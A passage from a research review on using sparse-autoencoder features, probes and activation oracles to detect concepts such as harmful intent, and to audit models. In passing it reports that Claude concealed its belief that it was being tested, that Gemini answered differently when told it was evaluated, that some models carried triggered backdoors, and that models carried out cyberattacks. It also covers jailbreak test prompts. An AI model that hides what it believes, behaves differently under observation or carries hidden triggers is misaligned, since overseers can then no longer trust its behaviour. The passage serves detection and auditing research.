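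The feature probes also benefited from the data cleaning, since a sparse probe would otherwise probably have selected the question-mark feature. The comparison is still a fair test of which detector to use on clean data, but it understates how useful the dictionary was to the whole project.

### Wrong labels

Features can also help find individual mislabeled examples. In CoLA, the collection of sentences labeled for grammar, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that was active on ungrammatical text and had an AUROC of 0.76. They read the sentences that activated the feature but were labeled grammatical, and many looked ungrammatical. This led them to run the three-model vote mentioned earlier, which differed from 25% of the labels. An ordinary logistic regression trained on the original labels had identified many of the same errors, so the dictionary wasn't necessary here either.

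Measured against the majority vote on new sentences, the feature, a probe on 128 features, the logistic regression and the original labels were all about equally accurate. The feature's one advantage was on the sentences whose labels the vote had overturned. It was the most accurate on these, followed by the 128-feature probe, with the logistic regression well behind. This is probably because wrong labels can't change what activates a feature, whereas the logistic regression had learned all its weights from labels, some of which were wrong.

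These results also indicate how useful the feature would be for checking labels. When the feature and a label disagree about a sentence, exactly one of them matches the vote. The two are about equally accurate overall, so each is right in about half of their disagreements. A person who checked only those sentences would find that about half of the labels were wrong, compared with a quarter in a random sample. The same reasoning applies to the logistic regression, but it would catch fewer errors because it agrees with more of the wrong labels. These estimates assume that the vote is correct, which may be too generous, since native speakers had disagreed with far fewer of the labels.

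### Features that depend on one dataset

A cue can also be hard to recognize from its description because it looks relevant to the concept. Fomin developed a measure that tests a feature's usefulness across datasets instead of relying on what it appears to mean. He compared a feature probe trained on all his datasets with the probes trained with one dataset left out. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in the full probe and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight without dataset $i$, the feature's retention is

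$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.8 in the full probe. When datasets are left out one at a time, its weight usually stays above 0.7 but falls to 0.08 without one particular dataset. Its retention is then 0.08/0.8 = 0.1, so nearly all of its weight depended on that dataset. A negative retention means the weight changed sign.

Fomin classified features with retention below 0.5 as dataset shortcuts. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts on Llama 3.1 8B and 44% on Gemma 3 27B. The proportion depends heavily on the cut-off, ranging from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

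A simpler check would be to reject features that are active about equally often on malicious and harmless prompts. On Llama, rejecting every feature whose malicious-to-harmless ratio was below 1.5 would have caught 8 of the 14 shortcuts. One of the 6 it missed kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out. The check would also have rejected 13 features that weren't shortcuts.

The retention measure can also be wrong. Six of the shortcuts depended on Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password. A feature for requests to reveal a password could lose most of its weight without Mosscap, even though it detects a real kind of attack. Low retention is therefore a reason to inspect a feature, but it doesn't prove that the feature is spurious.

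Removing the 14 shortcuts from the Llama probe changed its AUROC on held-out datasets by only 0.001, because other features compensated. This suggests that deleting suspicious features is less effective than correcting the data, as Smith and colleagues did. An engineer also doesn't need a dictionary to discover that a probe relies on shortcuts. The ordinary probe's lower AUROC on held-out datasets already indicated a problem, though not which patterns were responsible.

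### Finding patterns without labels

Jiang and colleagues used features to find unexpected patterns in unlabeled data. They took 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune Tulu 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1 8B, and looked for features of the prompts that tended to occur with particular features of the responses. To measure this, they used normalized pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}.$$

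Here $p(i)$ is the share of examples in which feature $i$ is active, and $p(i,j)$ is the share in which features $i$ and $j$ are both active. The score is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if they always occur together. If one feature is active in 2% of examples, another in 3%, and both in 1.5%, they occur together 25 times as often as they would by chance, and the score is 0.77. The researchers then removed pairs with similar descriptions, such as "dog" and "pet", because correlations between them are unsurprising.

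In the Tulu data, features for mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompts were correlated with a feature for "hope" in the responses because many answers to math problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". The developers had told the model that generated the data to use this phrase, although it isn't clear whether they wanted Tulu to learn it. Tulu learned it and was most likely to use it when a problem had several parts and involved a character. It also used the phrase in answers to some coding questions with these properties.

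Jiang and colleagues also asked a language model to find correlations in the same data, and it missed this one. They then hid 10 texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The features recovered the hidden patterns, while the language model's findings changed when the texts were shuffled. But these comparisons don't rule out that a simpler method would work. Counting repeated phrases in the Tulu responses would probably have found "I hope it is correct", though not the kinds of prompt that triggered it.

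### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are best suited to this kind of discovery. They distinguish tasks that start with a known concept, such as detecting harmful intent, from tasks that aim to find an unknown one, such as learning which properties of a headline attract clicks. By "unknown", they mean only that the researcher can't name the concept in advance. It may turn out to be something as familiar as surprise.

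They argue that this distinction explains why some SAE studies report failures and others successes. The large negative results on detection and steering concern known concepts, for which labeled examples or a well-worded prompt work well. Labeled examples and prompts are less suited to listing concepts nobody has thought of. A dictionary provides a long but manageable list of features, from which the researcher can select those that predict an outcome.

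Their best argument is that errors matter less in discovery. Once a feature has suggested a concept, the researcher can label the data for that concept directly and no longer needs the feature. Suppose a feature for questions is active on only half of the headlines that contain them. As a detector, it would miss the other half, but it could still suggest that questions attract clicks. The researcher could then test this by finding all the headlines with questions and comparing their click counts with those of other headlines.

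In one example, Movva and colleagues examined the human judgments that developers use to train chat models. They looked for features that predicted which of two responses people preferred, and found that toxic responses often won and responses emphasizing environmental sustainability often lost. A developer would want to know this before training a model on those preferences. The method required labels showing which response people preferred, but no separate labels for toxicity or sustainability.

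Kantamneni and colleagues found that an ordinary probe exposed both of the dataset faults they examined, which weakens the claim that SAEs have a special advantage in discovery. Peng and colleagues' argument addresses false leads, but not faults for which the dictionary has no feature, which leave the researcher with no hypothesis to test. They acknowledge that some people consider known concepts more important, and they don't rule out that SAEs will become useful for these too. They largely concede that current SAEs are not the best tool for detecting known concepts such as harmful intent or deception, though SAEs may improve the data used to train a better one.

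### Auditing models

Researchers can look for faults in a model by comparing its responses with those of another model. Jiang and colleagues counted how often each feature was active in each model's responses, had a language model summarize the largest differences, and had another check them. LLaVA-Next, an image-processing model built from the text model Vicuna, inserted words such as "nobody" where they made no sense more often than Vicuna did. In another comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more formally structured answers to programming tasks when told that it was being evaluated. In each comparison, the differences found using features were larger on average than those found by a language model that compared the responses directly, and the direct comparison cost two to eight times as much.

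Such comparisons reveal only behavior that shows up in the text. To look inside a model, an auditor might break a probe's direction into dictionary features and read the most important ones. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can mislead. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly and used a probe for truth on it. They ranked features by how closely their directions matched the probe's, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists.

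Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for 16 random features. The features that best match a probe may therefore reveal little about why the model gives an answer. This matters less when researchers are looking for a fault in the probe's training data, because they then want to know what the probe has learned. Removing features chosen by how active they were as well as by their directions had a larger effect, changing 17.6% of answers.

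Newer auditing tools can work without a dictionary. Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release using the method from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another reconstructs the activation from that description. The two copies are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate, which requires no labels. The auditor gets a written explanation instead of a list of features that each need a description.

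In the audit, these explanations revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers had to confirm their findings with other methods because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true explanations. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with these explanations outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

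An even simpler option is to use the model's own neurons, the individual units in its layers, which require no extra training. Bricken and colleagues considered neurons the likely next-best tool for finding spurious correlations, but less interpretable and less specific than features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons can help an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. They compare each neuron in the fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Some of their test models had backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only in response to a trigger.

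The teams that did much of the early work on SAEs have also changed their priorities. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to solving more immediate safety problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, but it now gives more weight to work likely to improve safety within 18 months, including monitoring for misalignment that models don't express in words and finding the causes of unwanted behavior.

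Lindsey expects tools that inspect activations to become more necessary, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic's recent investigations of unwanted behavior, including cyberattacks by its models on real people and systems, often depended on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. An investigator may not know at the start which concept to look for, and so may not have labeled data to train a probe.

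## Where labels are spent, and other ways to need fewer

An engineer who builds a detector uses labels to train its weights, to choose a feature, layer or setting, to set the threshold, and to check that it works. A ready-made feature removes the need for labels in the first task and could remove it in the second.

| Use of labels | Ordinary probe | Feature chosen by its description |
|---|---|---|
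| Training the weights | Tens to thousands of examples | None |
| Choosing a feature, layer or setting | A validation set, or settings fixed in advance | None, though the description often leads to a poor feature |
| Setting the threshold | Labeled examples or unlabeled traffic | Unlabeled traffic |
| Checking the detector | Labeled positives and negatives | The same |

Checking a detector can take almost as many labels as training one. In the harmful-intent experiments by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the distribution-shifted test set alone used 43% of the labeled prompts, and testing even a perfect ready-made feature would have required them. A practical check can be smaller. If a detector catches 60% of harmful prompts, about 92 labeled harmful prompts are enough to estimate that share to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. But the estimate holds only for the kinds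 of prompt in the sample, so checking the detector on a new kind of attack requires labeled examples of that attack.

The labels used to choose a probe's settings are the easiest to give up, even without a dictionary. Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed their probes' settings in advance, because someone with only a few positive examples can't spare any for validation. They also compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on spam, and probes on the larger models tended to need fewer positive examples. If that trend holds for harder concepts, a dictionary will save fewer training labels on larger models.

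### What unlabeled traffic can show

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, 100 of them harmful, and a feature catches 60% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The feature flags 60 harmful prompts and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 168 is correct.

As in the earlier malware example, unlabeled traffic gives a good estimate of the false alarm rate, since the feature flags 1.006% of all prompts and the true rate is 1%. But the number of flags is almost useless for estimating the share of harmful prompts caught. In a sample of one million prompts, the feature would flag 9,999 if it caught none of the harmful ones and 10,099 if it caught them all, and the count varies by about 100 between samples by chance alone.

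Reading a random sample of the unflagged prompts hardly helps. Only 40 of the 989,941 are missed positives, so a person would have to read nearly 25,000 on average to find one. Reading the flagged prompts is quicker, but it finds only positives that the feature already catches. The engineer has to get positives from other sources, such as past incidents or experts who write attacks. The same applies to an ordinary probe, whose threshold can also be set from unlabeled traffic.

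A probe can also have a low false alarm rate on traffic overall but a high one for some users. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments on Gemini flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.7% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks. It missed 9% of short attacks and 42% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Measuring these differences requires labeled examples of each kind.

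A second detector can remove many of the false alarms. Kramár and colleagues used the probe to classify the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to a language model. Passing 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone. In the example above, a language model would have to check 10,059 flagged prompts. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, about 100 false alarms would remain, few enough for a person to read. The language model couldn't recover the 40 harmful prompts that the feature had missed.

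### What a dictionary costs

The SAE that Tillman and Mossing used on GPT-4o took far more text and computation to train than a probe. It was trained on 136 billion tokens of ordinary text and 7.7 billion tokens of chat. A labeled training set of 1,000 passages with 500 tokens each has half a million tokens, so the SAE needed nearly 290,000 times as much text. The language model had to process all of that text to produce the activations for training the SAE.

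The cost makes sense only if many detectors share it. If the dictionary costs $D$, each label costs $c$, and the dictionary saves $s$ labels per concept, it pays for itself once the number of concepts exceeds

$$\frac{D}{s\,c}.$$

Suppose a dictionary costs $100,000 and saves 500 labels per concept. At $2 per label, the engineer needs 100 concepts to recover the cost, but at $50 for an expert's label, only 4. The concepts also have to be detectable in the same model at the layer the SAE covers. A larger problem is that $s$, the number of labels saved per concept, was about zero on average when Kantamneni and colleagues compared last-token probes. If a dictionary saves no labels, label savings can't recover its cost, however many concepts share it.

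A public SAE removes the need to train one, but not every model has one. Tyagi and Heimersheim found SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B. For Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters, they had to use transcoders instead, and for the 32-billion-parameter version they found neither. For a closed model such as GPT-4o, only the developer has the activations needed to train an SAE.

Once the dictionary exists, a detector that uses one feature can take about as little compute to run as a linear probe. A TopK SAE has to compute every feature to find the largest ones. After the SAE was trained, Tillman and Mossing replaced this rule with one threshold shared by all features, so each feature could be computed separately.

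### Examples written by a language model

An engineer can avoid labeling existing texts by asking a language model to write new ones with or without the property, so that the instruction supplies the label. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) describes a small version of this, in which an agent builds a concept direction on demand. The agent writes 25 pairs of sentences that differ only in the concept, such as a female or male subject, and uses the difference of means as the direction. This suits concepts that a single word can convey, but there is often no such word for harmful intent.

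*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measures how many machine-written conversations a probe needs. Four language models wrote training conversations for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Checkervarty trained attention-pooled probes on 10 to 590 of these conversations and tested them on 14 other datasets. The main results are for Gemma 3 27B.

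For the first two concepts, training on 80 conversations gave an AUROC within a few hundredths of that from 590, provided the prompt to the writing model described the kinds of conversation in the tests. For instruction-following, cutting the number of conversations from 590 to 80 lowered the AUROC by up to 0.21. When the prompt lacked that description, instruction-following probes averaged an AUROC of only 0.71, even with 590 conversations.

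Instruction-following can fail in several ways, including needless refusals, contradictions of a supplied document and embellishment. Probes learned each kind of failure easily when they were trained and tested on the same kind, making half of their eventual improvement after about 11 conversations, compared with 7 for the other two concepts. But examples of one kind helped little with the others. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation had an AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds, compared with 0.80 for instruction-following.

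An engineer can run the same transfer test before collecting any real data. They list the kinds of conversation the concept covers, have a language model write examples of each, train a probe on one kind and test it on the rest. If transfer is poor, the training set needs examples of every kind. The test can't reveal a kind the engineer left out of the list. For harmful intent, the most likely omission is a new kind of attack.

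Even this experiment used many labels outside the training set. Checkervarty used between 290 and 1,908 labeled examples per concept to decide when to stop training each probe, and another 6,462 in total for testing. GPT-4o had labeled the high-stakes test examples. For the other two concepts, two language models had to agree with the intended label, and people checked 30% to 40% of the examples by hand. If the models that write the examples and those that label the tests make the same mistake about harm, a probe can learn it and still score well.

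For Google's cyberattack probes, Kramár and colleagues had security experts select and label short attacks and harmless requests that resemble them. For ordinary negatives, they used chat and coding prompts from real users, with personal information removed, and examples from Gemini's training data. They used synthetic conversations for attacks that become clear only over several turns and for harmless exchanges that develop similarly. The experts therefore worked mainly on the cases that are hardest to tell apart, and the negatives from ordinary traffic needed little labeling.

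The team left very long prompts out of the training data because training on them cost 22 times as much. A probe with a better way of combining tokens recovered most of the lost accuracy on long prompts without any long training examples. This reduced the amount of training data needed and didn't require a dictionary.

### Looking for the concept without labels

Contrast-consistent search trains a probe without labels by relying on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, add "Yes" and then "No" to each question and save the model's activation for both versions. They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the probe could simply detect which word ends the text. The probe then gives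 the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, and training minimizes

$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+,\,p^-)^2 .$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. To detect harmful prompts, an engineer could use the question of whether a request is harmful. A probe with every output reversed can have the same loss, so the engineer still needs a few labels to find out which end of the scale means "true".

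Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that features unrelated to truth can satisfy the consistency conditions used by contrast-consistent search. For example, a probe has zero loss if it gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 whenever a question mentions bananas, and does the reverse otherwise. In their experiments, contrast-consistent search and other unsupervised methods tended to find the most prominent feature in the activations, which could be the opinion of a character in the prompt rather than whether the answer is true.

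Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) confirmed the problem in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B which of two solutions to a math problem was correct. When they added a character who agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, presumably because it is less prominent. Nearly every method sorted political statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy.

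Another difficulty is that unlabeled data from a real service will be almost entirely harmless. Canavan and colleagues tested whether probes could tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on sets that were 99% or 100% safe. The unsupervised methods never exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. On Llama 3.1 70B, a probe trained on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87. A program can label such statements automatically, and here those labels from an unrelated task worked better than no labels. On the 8B model, though, the same kind of probe scored only 0.67, and an engineer without labeled commands wouldn't have known which result to expect.

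The reading vectors that Zou and colleagues proposed in 2023 also rely on prominence. Tillman and Mossing tested a version on GPT-4o. They questioned the model about each passage, as in prompted probing, and took the differences between the resulting activations for all pairs of passages. The detector was the first principal component of these differences. They used labels only to decide which end of the direction meant "present".

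With few labels, this method sometimes matched prompted probing, but it never beat asking GPT-4o directly. Using labels to compare only passages from different classes made little or no difference. Since the method needs a prompt, it has no clear advantage over zero-shot prompting in this setting. Tillman and Mossing suggest that Zou and colleagues got better results because they used Llama 2 models, which were less able to answer directly.

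A dictionary avoids one weakness of these methods because it keeps thousands of directions, including less prominent ones, but somebody still has to choose among them. Yoo and Skapars had a language model make a similar choice among principal components for deception, and this worked better than taking the most prominent ones.

### Models trained to describe activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An engineer could ask it whether a user seems to want help with a crime, without finding a feature or training a probe. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question. At an early layer, they scale the other model's activations to match the oracle's own and add them to the oracle's activations at the placeholders.

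They trained their oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about a model's instructions, and others came from seven labeled classification datasets. A third task, which requires no labels, was to predict the words before or after the point where an activation came from. Training took 10 GPU hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter one. As with a dictionary, the same training can serve many concepts, and a new concept requires only a new question.

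One test used models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. On three of four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best alternative. The secrets in these tasks don't appear in the text, so a language model reading the conversation might miss them.

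An oracle can often be wrong. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on secret words, and they were right 17% to 65% of the time. The oracles' stated confidence was useless for identifying wrong answers, and on one model it was higher on average when the answer was wrong. Agreement among 20 sampled answers was a better measure, and five labeled secret words were enough to calibrate it. Scoring a fixed list of possible answers raised accuracy on every oracle and more than doubled it on at least one. A harm detector could use "yes" and "no" as its list, but the engineer would still need labeled examples to check it.

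It is also hard to tell whether an oracle uses anything beyond the text. It might reconstruct the prompt from the activations and then answer as if it had read it, in which case zero-shot prompting would work as well. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a test that gives the oracle activations from the same tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ.

Further training can make an oracle worse at the task an auditor needs it for. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models with a secret word, expecting them to become specialists. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret word and 35% for those trained on a model with the same word. Linear probes could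 still detect the word inside the specialist oracles, so the information had reached them but was missing from their answers. An auditor who didn't know the secret word could easily conclude from such an answer that the model had no secret.

The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which train without labels, often produce explanations that get the theme right and the details wrong. For a text about a royal dynasty, an explanation might name a king whom the text never mentions. Claims that recur on neighboring tokens are more likely to be true. An investigator can check for this recurrence when reading a few conversations, but generating and comparing explanations for every prompt would take far more compute than running a probe.

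### The model's own refusal

A chat model's refusals signal harmful intent with no extra work, since the model has to respond to each request anyway. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) used refusals as a baseline for other detectors on 15 open models. The test set had 2,248 reworded prompts. Some put harmful requests into slang, persuasive arguments or jailbreaks, and others gave harmless requests alarming words or the format of a jailbreak. The median model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones.

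For a fair comparison, they set each detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model had refused. The table gives the median results.

| Detector | Labeled training prompts | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 0 | 32.1% |
| Classifier on word frequencies | 4,000 | 23.9% |
| Linear probe at the end of the request | 4,000 | 31.5% |
| Linear classifier on text embeddings | 4,000 | 32.7% |
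| Llama Guard 3, a ready-made safety classifier | 0 | 39.5% |
| Class-average detector just before the reply | 200 | 43.9% |

The last detector compares a prompt's activations with the averages for 100 harmful prompts that the model refused and 100 harmless ones that it answered. It did best mainly because it detected the model's decision to refuse. Detectors built to track refusal caught about as many harmful prompts. None of the 38 activation-based detectors used dictionary features. Those that were largely independent of the refusal decision caught at most 3 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the refusal itself did.

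Part of the gain also comes from how Mishra and colleagues counted refusals. They searched replies for standard phrases. In an audit of 135 harmful requests that this method counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitized answers, or refusals in different words. A better count would make the free baseline harder to beat.

More labels did not always help. Just before the reply, a linear probe trained on 100 examples per class caught 8 percentage points more than the refusal did, but one trained on 2,000 per class caught 2.5 points fewer than the refusal. The probe's advantage had come from the refusal decision, and the extra labels moved the probe away from it.

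The threshold also depended heavily on which harmless prompts Mishra and colleagues used to set it. When they used only prompts with alarming words, the linear probe at the end of the request caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the refusal did. But at that threshold it flagged 59% of harmless prompts in a jailbreak format, compared with 4% for the refusal. An engineer who sets the threshold on ordinary traffic could miss this problem, because such prompts may be rare there.

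Refusals are least useful for detecting harmful requests when the model is willing to help with them. The models refused 65% of harmful requests with changed surface wording but only 5% of those presented with a persuasive argument, and a detector that follows the refusal decision shares much of this weakness. On persuasive prompts, the linear probe at the end of the request had an AUROC 0.11 higher than the linear classifier on text embeddings, but only after training on 2,000 labeled examples per class.
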